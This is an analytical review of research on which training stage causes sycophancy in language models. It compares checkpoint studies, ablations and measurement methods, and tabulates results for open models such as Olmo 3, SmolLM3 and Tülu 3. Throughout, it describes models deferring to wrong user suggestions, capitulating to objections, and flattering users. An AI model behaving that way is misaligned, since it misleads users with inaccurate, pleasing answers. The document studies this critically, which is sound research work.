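# Apportioning blame for a model behavior among pretraining, fine-tuning and preference optimization

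## What is being asked when a behavior is traced to a training stage?

Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with its users or flatter them when the evidence points the other way. Developers train models in several stages, and researchers disagree about which stage the tendency comes from. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) concludes that preference optimization, which makes preferred responses more likely than rejected ones, is "likely not the primary cause". *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (Gupta, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that susceptibility to misleading cues in a prompt, such as a user's wrong guess, is "largely shaped by alignment tuning rather than pretraining".

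The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Gupta and colleagues compare raw models with their released versions, whose additional training includes supervised fine-tuning, one of the stages Yang and colleagues hold mainly responsible. A behavior that arose during supervised fine-tuning would be consistent with both papers. How much they still disagree depends on which behavior each team measured and on what it means for a behavior to come from a stage.

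### The stages of training

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers adjust the model's parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next in an enormous body of text. Formally, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over every position t in the text. The Allen Institute for AI released the Olmo 3 family of models together with their training data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics and encyclopedia articles.

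The pretraining objective does not require a model to answer questions. Lambert (2025) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later training stages. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", a model fresh from pretraining may continue with the same question about Germany and then about Italy.

Many developers then train on a smaller, more selective mix, a phase they call mid-training. The term has no standard definition, as *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) points out. In Olmo 3 it covers 100 billion tokens. Roughly 6 percent of them are instructions with answers, some taken from the fine-tuning data of an earlier model, Tülu 3, and another 8 percent are written-out reasoning. For *SmolLM3* (2025), a smaller open model, Hugging Face introduced instruction and reasoning data in the last phase of pretraining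 proper and used "mid-training" for two later phases, one for long documents and one for reasoning. So a base model, which is the model before anyone trains it to act as an assistant, may already have seen many exemplary replies to users' requests. When a recent base model agrees with users, ordinary web text is only one possible source of that behavior.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the base model to answer prompts. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now pairs prompts with the responses the model should give. The SFT data for Olmo 3 Instruct, the assistant version of Olmo 3, contain about 2.15 million prompts. Other language models wrote many of the responses. For example, Ettinger and colleagues replaced answers by older OpenAI models in existing datasets with answers by GPT-4.1.

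Preference optimization works on whole responses. Its raw material is a prompt with two responses, one chosen and one rejected. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model r to such choices and then train the language model π to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where x is a prompt, y is the model's response, and the KL term measures how far the model has moved from π_ref, the copy with which the stage began. A large β keeps the model close to that copy, and a small β permits larger changes for the sake of reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, measuring each against the starting copy. The starting copy therefore appears in the objective itself, and what preference optimization does to a model depends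 by construction on the model that enters it. That is awkward for anyone who wants to give the stage a fixed share of the blame.

In early systems, preference optimization used people's comparisons of answers, but in Olmo 3 Instruct no person ranks the answers. For some of the roughly 260,000 prompts, the chosen response comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model of the same family with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model writes the better answer. For others, a GPT model judges the responses.

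Some recipes end with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced. The model earns a reward only when a check shows its response to be correct, as with a mathematics problem whose solution is known, so the reward does not depend on a user's approval. The label is looser in practice, since the last stage of Olmo 3 also includes general chat, where a program often cannot check correctness.

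Many models depart from this conventional order. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, alternated twice between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and that leading commercial models now go through many rounds of training. The released SmolLM3 is a weighted average of the parameters of several copies, with 90% of the weight on preference-optimized copies and 10% on a mid-training copy. Asking what "the" supervised fine-tuning stage did makes clear sense only if the model has a simple training history.

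### Checkpoints and ablations

Researchers reconstruct such a history from checkpoints, which are copies of a model's parameters that developers save during training. For the first OLMo models, *OLMo* (2024) lists more than 500 intermediate checkpoints, saved every 1,000 training steps. In a checkpoint study, researchers give the same test to successive checkpoints of one training run. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, did this with 13 checkpoints from five lineages, each running from a base model to a released model.

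Such a study can establish that a score rose or fell between two copies of a model, but anything that changed between them could explain the difference: the data, the objective, the conversation format, or the amount of further training. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine from their measurements which part of a training recipe produces which property. Gupta and colleagues suspect that unusual pretraining data explain the one base model that breaks their pattern, but add that comparing checkpoints cannot test this idea.

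In an ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces one ingredient of training, repeats the training that follows, and compares the results. Ettinger and colleagues did this for an intermediate version of their mid-training mix, with one run that included the instruction and reasoning data and one that left them out. Both runs used 100 billion tokens. The average score on tests of the base model was 50.7 with the data and 48.8 without. Because other text replaced the omitted data, the difference measures the effect of using those data instead of more of everything else in the mix.

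That experiment concerned skills such as mathematics and coding, but the design would work equally well for sycophancy. The obstacle is the compute required. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, while its checkpoints are free to download. This helps explain why so much of the evidence comes from checkpoint studies.

### Kinds of sycophancy

In ordinary English, a sycophant flatters the powerful for gain. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that AI researchers have largely dropped the motive and use the word for a pattern in a model's outputs. They reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviors in them by whether the model yields to the user's position or caters to the user as a person, and by whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94.3 percent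 agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts differed substantially over which behaviors count as sycophancy. The dispute about training stages concerns four of these behaviors.

A model shows *deference* when it shifts toward an answer or opinion that the user states. In a factual case, a user writes, "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney. What is it?" and the model replies "Sydney", although it replies "Canberra" when the user asks without suggesting an answer. A user's guess is evidence, sometimes good evidence, so researchers use questions that the model answers correctly on its own and test whether a wrong suggestion changes its answer.

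*Capitulation* happens later in a conversation, when the model gives up its answer because the user objects. Say the model has correctly stated that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The user replies, "Are you sure? That doesn't sound right", and the model apologizes and says the temperature is higher, even though the user gave no reason and no alternative. Yao and colleagues trace capitulation and deference to different parts of training, although capitulation may look like delayed deference.

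With *opinion agreement*, there is no correct answer for the model to abandon. For example, a model might say the minimum wage should rise when the user introduces herself as a union organizer, but say it shouldn't when the user is a shop owner who says he can barely meet his payroll. Neither answer is a mistake on its own, so the behavior is visible only in the correlation between the model's answers and users' views. On a question with two options, a neutral model would agree with users half the time.

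A model shows *social sycophancy* when it protects a user's self-image excessively, which can happen even if the user asserts nothing. For example, a man writes that he read his sister's diary because he was worried about her, and asks whether that was wrong. The model tells him that his concern shows how much he cares, and doesn't mention her privacy. Some tact is normal in such a reply, so researchers compare the model's replies with what people write in response to the same request.

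A model can rank high on one of these behaviors and low on another. Ye and colleagues point out that Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model on SycEval, a test built on rebuttals, and the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy. The opposing papers on training stages also measure different behaviors. Yang and colleagues use both of those tests and a third for opinion agreement. Gupta and colleagues study suggested answers alongside cues that express no user's view, such as wrongly labeled examples, and they leave out the "Are you sure?" challenge. One stage could be the main source of deference but contribute little to capitulation, and a paper on either would still report a finding about "sycophancy".

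### Four questions in one

Even when the behavior is specified, asking where it comes from can mean asking at which checkpoint it first appears. The answer depends partly on which models the test can measure. Yao and colleagues had to leave one base model, OLMo-2, out of their conversational test because it stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Had they scored it as never capitulating, the zero would have reflected its inability to take the test. When a behavior first appears is also a poor guide to its strength, since it can be weak in a base model and become a serious problem only after later training.

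The question can be about size, meaning how much each stage changes the behavior. The natural measure is the score after a stage minus the score before it. Suppose a model follows wrong suggestions on 30 percent of questions after pretraining, 60 percent after SFT and 62 percent after preference optimization. SFT then added 30 points and preference optimization added 2.

Those figures show what would have happened without the last stage, because omitting it leaves the previous checkpoint, at 60 percent. For an earlier stage, they can be badly misleading. If the developers had skipped SFT, preference optimization might have taken the base model from 30 percent to 62 by itself, in which case skipping SFT would not have changed the final score. It might equally have left the model at 30. The three scores are consistent with both outcomes, and only rerunning preference optimization on the base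 model would show which is right.

Sometimes it is unclear what the rerun should be. Lambert stresses that RLHF needs a strong starting point, so a pipeline without SFT may not produce an assistant usable enough to test for sycophancy. Other omissions are feasible. Ettinger and colleagues produced a variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, by running reinforcement learning directly on the base model, without SFT or preference optimization.

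The question may also be who is responsible for the behavior, and identifying the training stage does not settle that. Yang and colleagues note that the usual account, in which preference optimization makes models sycophantic, tends to direct attention to users' preferences and away from developers' decisions. In Olmo 3, however, the developers decided to treat the larger model's response as the better one, and they chose the final preference-optimized checkpoint partly through "vibe tests", their term for trying out the candidates and judging for themselves. Human preferences can also enter through SFT, because the models that write much of the SFT data have themselves been through preference optimization. Yang and colleagues concede that their evaluation cannot identify this upstream influence.

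Tracing a behavior to a training stage affects where developers look for a remedy and who is held accountable. Some researchers assume that preference optimization is at fault and subtract a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. Yang and colleagues argue that mitigation should begin earlier, with the selection of data for pretraining and SFT. Later training can sometimes correct what earlier training introduced, but a developer who repairs only the reward will miss any sycophancy that the model acquired earlier. If users' own preferences produce sycophancy, developers can say that they gave people what they asked for. That defense is much weaker if the source is data that the developers selected. Yang and colleagues add that developers tend to gain from the engagement that sycophantic models attract, while users bear most of the risk.

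## Are base models already sycophantic?

The first evidence that sycophancy might predate preference optimization came from questions of opinion. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues at Anthropic showed language models a short biography of an invented user, followed by a question on which people disagree, and counted how often the model picked the answer that such a user would favor. Larger models, up to 52 billion parameters, agreed with the user much more often than small ones. Models with no RLHF training agreed about as much as models with many steps of it. Perez and colleagues called this worrying but perhaps to be expected, since internet text contains many conversations between people with similar views.

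### Opinion agreement at three companies

In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) gave the same questions to Google's PaLM base models and to Flan-PaLM, the versions with supervised fine-tuning on instructions. The base models also agreed with users, and their agreement rose by 19.8 percent from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by another 10.0 percent from 62 to 540 billion. Fine-tuning the smallest model on instructions, without preference comparisons, raised its agreement by 26.0 percent. When the researchers removed the biographies, the models no longer favored the options that matched the users' views, so those views had caused the agreement.

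Wei and colleagues suggest in a footnote that larger models may be better at working out which option fits the user, which would explain part of the growth in sycophancy scores with size without any greater tendency to agree. A small model that can't infer a libertarian's view of a tax question from her biography will score near 50 percent, however strong its tendency to agree.

In a more famous experiment from the same paper, Flan-PaLM models agree that 1 + 1 = 956446 because a professor of mathematics says so. The result covers only Flan-PaLM, so it doesn't show that base models abandon facts. The paper also describes the Anthropic finding in two ways, first as RLHF increasing sycophancy and later as RLHF failing to reduce sycophancy and sometimes increasing it, so secondhand accounts may repeat either version.

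In August 2023 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist put Perez's questions about natural language processing research to OpenAI's models. The base models davinci and davinci-002 sided with the user 53.7 and 53.5 percent of the time, slightly above the 50 percent expected from indifference, and larger models were no more likely to agree than smaller ones. The instruction-trained models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 clearly did tend to agree with the user. Yao and colleagues cite this as a failure to replicate the Anthropic result.

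Perez suggested that the results might differ because the Anthropic team had counted the questions on which the agreeing answer was likelier, while nostalgebraist had averaged that answer's probability. A model that gives the agreeing answer a 55 percent probability on every question would score 100 percent by the first method and 55 percent by the second. But when nostalgebraist recomputed the results by Perez's method, they came out much the same. Another reader noticed that Anthropic's prompts ended with "I believe the best answer is" and the replication's did not. Adding the phrase raised davinci's score to 56.7 percent and lowered davinci-002's to 52.6 percent.

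Others doubted that Anthropic's zero-step model was a base model. In Anthropic's published recipe, RLHF started from a model that had already been through context distillation, a form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to behave as if a certain prompt were always present. That prompt contained fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful assistant, which might well have taught the model to agree before RLHF began. Perez replied that the paper had not used context distillation, and the paper describes the zero-step models as pretrained.

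The obvious technical explanations failed, and the remaining possible cause is the models themselves, which three companies trained on different text. A base model continues a document rather than answering a user, so whether the next speaker agrees depends on what sort of document the prompt resembles. A script with a "Human" and an "Assistant" might resemble text from websites where people mostly agree or from websites where they mostly don't, depending on what a company collected.

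### Base models that barely flip

Gupta and colleagues used questions with correct answers to test five models that anyone can download (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B), each as a base model and as an "instruct" model, the developer's released assistant. They tried seven misleading cues. Only one, in which the user suggests a wrong answer, tests deference to a user. The other six are an irrelevant argument for a wrong option, a true but irrelevant fact that points to it, worked examples with wrong labels, worked examples with an accidental pattern (two versions), and a fabricated earlier turn in which the assistant has already chosen the wrong option.

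Each test item is a pair of prompts, identical except for the cue. A pair counts as flipped if the model answers the plain question correctly but chooses the wrong letter suggested by the cue when the cue is present, and as resisted if it answers correctly both times. Gupta and colleagues exclude all remaining pairs. They report that four of the five base models had roughly 0.2 to 4 percent as many flipped pairs as their instruct versions, while the Qwen2.5 base model had more than its instruct version.

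Those percentages are ratios of counts. Llama's base model flipped on 11 pairs and its instruct version on 5,953, which gives 0.2 percent, but the base model also had far fewer usable pairs. Dividing the flipped pairs by the flipped and resisted pairs together gives rates:

| Family | Base model: flipped of usable pairs | Rate | Instruct model: flipped of usable pairs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
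| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 of 3,173 | 0.3% | 5,953 of 12,686 | 47% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62 of 3,987 | 1.6% | 5,222 of 16,458 | 32% |
| Mistral-7B | 95 of 1,437 | 6.6% | 5,626 of 11,290 | 50% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 280 of 3,707 | 7.6% | 7,146 of 11,046 | 65% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5,580 of 10,248 | 54% | 3,677 of 15,583 | 24% |

The difference between the base and instruct models is smaller but still present. Mistral's base model flips about 13 percent as often as its instruct version, compared with 1.7 percent based on the ratio of counts.

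The missing pairs are the bigger worry. Mistral's base model has an eighth as many usable pairs as its instruct version. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because Yao and colleagues found that both models correctly answer 58 percent of plain questions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The prompt is a more likely cause. Gupta and colleagues gave each base model the instruct model's exact prompt, so that only the weights would differ, and then recorded which letter from A to P the model assigned the highest probability of coming next. Instruct models have learned to answer with a single letter when asked for one. A base model has had much less reason to learn this, so its most probable letter may have little to do with the question.

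Some of the detailed counts look like this kind of failure. When the cue was a misleading argument, Llama's base model had 41 usable pairs and OLMo's had none, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that base models rarely gave a readable letter there. On the one cue that uses the Hindsight Neglect dataset, the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo base models each flipped on no pairs and resisted on exactly 81. Four separately trained models would be unlikely to match exactly if their answers depended on the questions. A simpler explanation is that each gave one fixed letter throughout. Such a model is scored correct wherever that letter is the answer, and no cue can flip it.

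Qwen2.5's base model, by contrast, had 10,248 usable pairs, so the test evidently worked on it, and the model flipped on more than half of them. Gupta and colleagues point out that Qwen's developers used earlier instruct models to filter its pretraining data and write some of it. That data might have taught the model to follow cues. It might also have taught the model to answer in the required format, in which case Qwen would be the one base model whose susceptibility the test could detect.

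A cue might also affect a model's internal activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its output, without changing its answer. To test this, Gupta and colleagues sorted the prompts by whether the *instruct* model had flipped or resisted, ran the same prompts through the base model, and measured how well the base model's activations separated the two groups. Their measure was the probability that a flipped prompt scores higher than a resisted one, so 0.5 is chance. Because flipped questions might just be harder, they repeated the test without the cues. For the cue of a user's suggested answer, the base models in the four families other than Qwen scored 0.70 with the cue and 0.54 without it. For five of the other cues, the averages were 0.54 with the cue and 0.52 without it.

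The user's suggestion is therefore the only cue that clearly affects the base models, and the only one that tests deference. Gupta and colleagues conclude that later training shapes most of the susceptibility, but their evidence supports this better for the other cues than for sycophancy itself. In OLMo-2, the only family whose intermediate checkpoints they examined, flipping rose most between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning.

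### Gap, push and flip

Yao and colleagues argue that counting flips confuses how far a claim moves a model with how firmly the model held its original answer. They tested 13 checkpoints from OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu 3 (which starts from the Llama base model), Qwen2.5 and Mistral on four multiple-choice datasets. They presented each question first on its own and then after a sentence that names one of the options, drawn from a bank of 40. The speaker in that sentence may be the user, a stranger or a professor, and may be tentative or insistent. Every prompt ends with "Answer:", after which the researchers read the probabilities of the option letters.

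Let â be the model's own answer to the plain question, x the option that the added sentence s names, p₀ the probabilities without the sentence and p those with it. Then

gap₀ = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x),

gap(s) = log p(â | s) − log p(x | s),

push = gap₀ − gap(s).

The first quantity, gap₀, is the lead of the model's answer over the suggested one, which Yao and colleagues use to measure firmness. The push is how much the sentence reduces that lead. A flip occurs when x becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as gap₀. All three quantities are differences of natural logarithms, measured in logits. A change of one logit multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7.

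Suppose a base model gives the correct answer, C, a probability of 0.60 and the wrong answer, B, 0.20, so its gap₀ is log(0.60/0.20), or about 1.1. After further training, the model gives C 0.95 and B 0.01, which raises gap₀ to log 95, or about 4.6. A user then writes "I think the answer is B", and the push is 2 in both cases. The base model's gap falls to 1.1 − 2 = −0.9, so it switches to B. The trained model's gap falls to 2.6, so C is still about 13 times as likely as B and the model keeps its answer. A test that counts changed answers would score the trained model as less sycophantic, although the user's claim moved both gaps by the same amount.

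Real models behave much like this. Post-training, meaning everything after the base model, multiplied the typical lead by between 2 and 20, depending on the lineage and dataset, while accuracy on three of the four datasets changed by only a few points. On MMLU, the released models typically gave their chosen answer a probability of 0.89 or more, but they were right only 57 to 71 percent of the time. The larger leads make models more resistant to correction when they are wrong, as well as to bad advice when they are right. Because the leads grew so much, the released models flipped less often than their base models when a user suggested a wrong answer, even though the suggestions shifted them no less.

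Every base model moved toward the suggested option. Yao and colleagues also compared how strongly different sentences move a model, such as "I insist" against "I think the answer might be", or a claim from a professor against one from a stranger who is almost always wrong. Across ten such comparisons, five lineages and four datasets, the difference had the same direction in the released model and its base model in 196 of 200 cases. They conclude that deference to a claim in the prompt comes from pretraining, and that later training mostly amplifies an existing ranking of sources.

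It is debatable how much of this is deference. Yao and colleagues included a control sentence, "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, yet across their models it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In the base models, every source had an effect close to the control's. A professor's statement or the user's own opinion added about one logit beyond it, and a stranger described as nearly always wrong had about the same effect as the control. Language models tend to repeat what has just appeared in their context, which could explain a good part of the base models' behavior. The base models still gave a real but modest extra weight to people who might know the answer. Later training raised this extra weight to between two and four logits in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed it in the Llama-3.1 models.

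*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans, 2026) applies nearly the same decomposition to a wider set of 56 models, from 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Under pressure toward a wrong answer, base models flipped on 23.3 percent of items and instruct models on 16.3 percent of the same items. The instruct models started with a lead for the correct answer that was typically 10.75 logits larger, but the pressure moved them somewhat further in raw logits. Instruct models were more robust in 17 of 23 matched pairs, and five of the six exceptions had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so a study of only small models could find that instruction tuning makes deference worse.

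### Objections after an answer

In the experiments described so far, the claim comes with the question. Yao and colleagues also let the model answer first and then replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." They sorted the questions into five groups by gap₀ to compare models at equal firmness.

The base models mostly kept their correct answers. They dropped at most a fifth in each group, except in the two least firm groups for Qwen2.5, and almost none in the firmest group. The released models dropped more than half of their least firm answers, with Llama-3.1 Instruct dropping nearly all of them, and between 6 and 52 percent of their firmest. Every post-trained checkpoint dropped a larger share than its base model at every level of firmness, including the Tülu 3 checkpoint that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but not preference optimization. The base models did less well on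 one dataset, whose questions have only two options.

This comparison rests on three base models, since OLMo-2 had dropped out of the conversational test. These models may repeat their answers after "Are you sure?" because they are confident or because they are continuing a pattern. If merely mentioning a letter makes a model likelier to choose it, the model's own first answer should have the same effect, and a bare objection names no rival letter to compete with it. Either way, the models don't capitulate, which is what matters for finding where capitulation comes from, but their steadiness shouldn't be taken as evidence of confidence.

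One earlier result seems to contradict this, but it is doubtful that the models tested were base models. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) challenged Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B with much the same objection, and the models dropped 40.7 and 51.7 percent of their correct answers. Yao and colleagues cite these as base models. In the paper's tables, however, "Base" labels the model without the intervention on its activations, and the paper doesn't specify whether the weights are those of a base or an instruct model. Gemma's sample replies open with phrases typical of a trained assistant, such as "You're right to question me!" and "My apologies". If both were instruct models, the figures are in line with those that Yao and colleagues found for released models, and there is no contradiction.

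### A sycophancy direction early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, look for the beginnings of sycophancy much earlier, during pretraining. At each of 17 checkpoints from the pretraining of Olmo 3 7B, they had the model write about a character named Alex who shows some trait, and then about an Alex who shows its opposite. They subtracted the average activations in the second case from those in the first to get a direction in the model's activation space, which they call a persona vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should make the trait more pronounced. A second language model scored the results.

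A usable direction for sycophancy appeared by the time the model had seen 0.22 percent of its pretraining data, and directions from early pretraining could still steer the finished assistant toward sycophancy. But at the earliest usable checkpoints, the persona vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pretraining, where 1 would mean an identical direction. Yao and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they describe the direction as inherited unchanged.

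Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that personas originate in pretraining and that later training adjusts how strongly they are expressed. This is convincing for the *capacity* to be sycophantic, since a model that has read many novels and forums can depict a flatterer, and assistant training can draw on that ability. The experiment therefore counts against the idea that preference optimization builds sycophancy from nothing. But it can't settle whether a base model defers to its users when nobody steers it. The same method finds a direction for evil just as early, and a working direction for evil is no reason to think that the base model behaves wickedly by default.

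### Differences between models and between tests

The sharpest remaining conflict is between Gupta and colleagues and Yao and colleagues, because both teams tested the base models of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. For suggested answers alone, Gupta and colleagues counted flips on 2 of 412 usable pairs for the Llama base model and 896 of 2,648 (34 percent) for the instruct model. Yao and colleagues found that, for the same kind of cue, base models flipped more readily than the models trained from them. Both teams used the same base weights, so the difference must come from how they tested the models.

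The distinction Yao and colleagues draw between push and flip doesn't reconcile the two papers, although they suggest it does. Extra firmness makes a post-trained model flip less, but Gupta and colleagues saw post-trained models flip far more.

The chat template, the markers that set off a user's message from the assistant's, can't be the whole explanation either. Yao and colleagues ran their base models inside the templates of the matching instruct models, and no sentence's effect changed by more than 1.3 logits. But they still placed "Answer:" at the start of the assistant's turn, which made a letter the natural continuation, and they compared only the letters on offer. When they let the models continue writing, the written letter almost always matched the one picked by that comparison, except that Mistral's base model declined to give a letter in up to a tenth of cases. De Marez and colleagues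 ended their prompts with "Answer: (" and also found that base models flipped more than instruct models overall. Gupta and colleagues describe no such lead-in. If their prompts had none, that would account for the lost pairs and the suspicious run of 81s as well as the near absence of flips. Rerunning their prompts with "Answer:" at the end would be an easy way to test this.

Until someone does, the low flip rates of those four base models are weak evidence that pretraining leaves a model unaffected by its user's suggestions. The rates don't show whether base models capitulate, because Gupta and colleagues left that challenge out.

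The kind of pressure explains other apparent conflicts. A base model can move toward a suggested answer and still keep its answer when asked "Are you sure?" without contradiction, because the suggestion names an option and the question doesn't. The effect of size may also differ by behavior, since inferring a political view from a biography takes much more skill than noticing "I think the answer is B." Opinion agreement grew steeply with size in the Anthropic and Google base models, whereas Yao and colleagues found that a plain suggestion moved Qwen2.5's base models by 1.4 to 2.8 logits at every size from 7 to 72 billion parameters.

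Some differences come from the models themselves. OpenAI's base models seem to have agreed with users less than Anthropic's and Google's, although the reason is hard to establish because the companies' training data are private. Open models also differ, even when one team gives them the same test. When Yao and colleagues replied to an answer with "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, Llama-3.1's base model switched its answer on about half of the questions, however firmly it had held its first answer. Mistral's base model switched some of its least firm answers and almost none of its firmest. Neither model had been trained as an assistant, so later training does not start from the same point for every developer.

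## How does sycophancy change across later checkpoints?

To see how later training affects these different starting points, Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every major checkpoint of three small open models: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), Olmo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion).

In SycEval, the model answers 500 grade-school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. For each right answer, another language model writes four versions of a rebuttal that argues for a wrong one, ranging from a plain contradiction to a fabricated citation. The score is the share of these rebuttals that turn the right answer into a wrong one. Each rebuttal is used twice, once as a reply to the model's answer and once before the question in a new conversation. The score therefore combines cases where the model abandons an answer it has given with cases where it defers to a claim made before it answers.

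The second test uses opinion questions from Perez, Ringer and colleagues, on which a neutral model scores 50 percent. The third, ELEPHANT, consists mainly of requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A language model judges whether each reply comforts the writer, avoids direct guidance or accepts the writer's premise, and the score averages four such rates.

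| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference optimization | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinion agreement | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Opinion agreement | Olmo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Opinion agreement | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
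| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score is at least 92 percent of the preference-optimized checkpoint's. Preference optimization raised the score in four of the nine rows, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mostly from pretraining and SFT, and that preference optimization has a small and inconsistent effect.

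For these three recipes, the table is good evidence against the common view that preference optimization turns a frank model into a sycophantic one. It is weaker evidence about what each earlier stage did, because a ratio of two scores doesn't measure how much of the behavior a stage caused. Measurements can also disagree for the same model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement in Olmo 3 7B Instruct emerges during DPO.

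### A missing column and a change of subject

The table omits the mid-training on reasoning that Hugging Face gave SmolLM3 between the base model and SFT. The SycEval score fell from 65.9 percent in the base model to 24.5 percent after this stage, and SFT raised it to 53.4 percent. SFT therefore more than doubled the score, although it looks like a reduction in the table, which goes straight from the base model to SFT.

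On opinion questions, agreement rose from 71.4 to 96.1 percent during mid-training, the highest figure for any SmolLM3 checkpoint, and SFT then lowered it to 91.8 percent. The same mid-training checkpoint had SmolLM3's lowest score on another test of sycophancy. This checkpoint writes out its reasoning as part of its reply. Yang and colleagues warn that its ELEPHANT scores are therefore not directly comparable with the others, and the written reasoning may also have affected its scores on the other two tests.

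The fall on SycEval came entirely from mathematics. Rebuttals overturned 65.6 percent of the base model's correct mathematics answers but only 8.2 percent after mid-training, while the medical figure rose slightly, from 66.1 to 69.6 percent. The combined score counts only challenges to correct answers, so mathematics gets more weight when a checkpoint solves more mathematics problems. Weighting the two subjects equally would raise the mid-trained model's score from 24.5 to 39 percent.

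The same split runs through all three models:

| Model | Mathematics: base | Mathematics: SFT | Medicine: base | Medicine: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 65.6% | 37.0% | 66.1% | 86.0% |
| Olmo 3 | 76.8% | 46.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 | 54.6% | 27.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

The SFT checkpoints have lower SycEval scores than their base models only because they gave in to pushback much less often in mathematics. On medical questions, they gave in more often. Perhaps a model trained on many worked solutions can redo a calculation when someone disputes it, but has no comparable way to check a medical fact.

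### Why base models score high on one test and low on another

In all three families, the base model has the highest SycEval score and the lowest ELEPHANT score. Both extremes are partly due to how Yang and colleagues had to prompt models that don't yet hold conversations.

For SycEval, the base model received a transcript with the question, its first answer and the user's rebuttal, followed by the label "Revised Answer:". A document with that label probably goes on to give a different answer, so the label alone could lead a model that continues documents to change its answer, even if it has no tendency to please the user. The later checkpoints received the rebuttal as an ordinary message, without the label. The rebuttals also name a wrong answer and often argue for it, whereas Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers when a user merely objects. The high SycEval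 scores are therefore poor evidence that base models give in more than assistants do.

Many of the base models' replies on ELEPHANT were incoherent. Yang and colleagues discarded these before calculating the base scores, leaving 15 to 48 percent of the replies, depending on the model and dataset. The base models comforted the writer in 37 to 47 percent of their coherent replies to requests for advice, compared with 65 to 84 percent after SFT. People who answered the same requests did so 19 percent of the time. The base models already often accepted the user's premise, and this changed little in most comparisons. This suggests that SFT taught the models an assistant's soothing manner more than it taught them to accept doubtful assumptions.

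Yang and colleagues also asked the models for one-word verdicts on the forum posts but left the results out of the combined score. On posts whose writers the forum had condemned, the SmolLM3 base model sided with the writer 0.2 percent of the time and the Olmo 3 base model 99.7 percent. Each model gave almost every post the same verdict, so neither figure measures sycophancy.

### Rises after supervised fine-tuning

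Comparisons among the later checkpoints avoid most of these problems, since all of them can hold a conversation. The largest rise among them was in Olmo 3's agreement with users' opinions. SFT added 8.0 points and DPO 2.2, but the final RLVR stage added 11.7. Comparing the SFT checkpoint with the finished model instead of the preference-optimized one reduces the lowest ratio in the table from 92 to 85 percent.

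This effect is surprising for a stage named for verifiable rewards. The general chat in Olmo 3's last stage is an obvious possible cause, but Yang and colleagues didn't test it separately. In Tülu 3, RLVR added only 1.5 points, while DPO added 7.2, mostly on philosophy questions.

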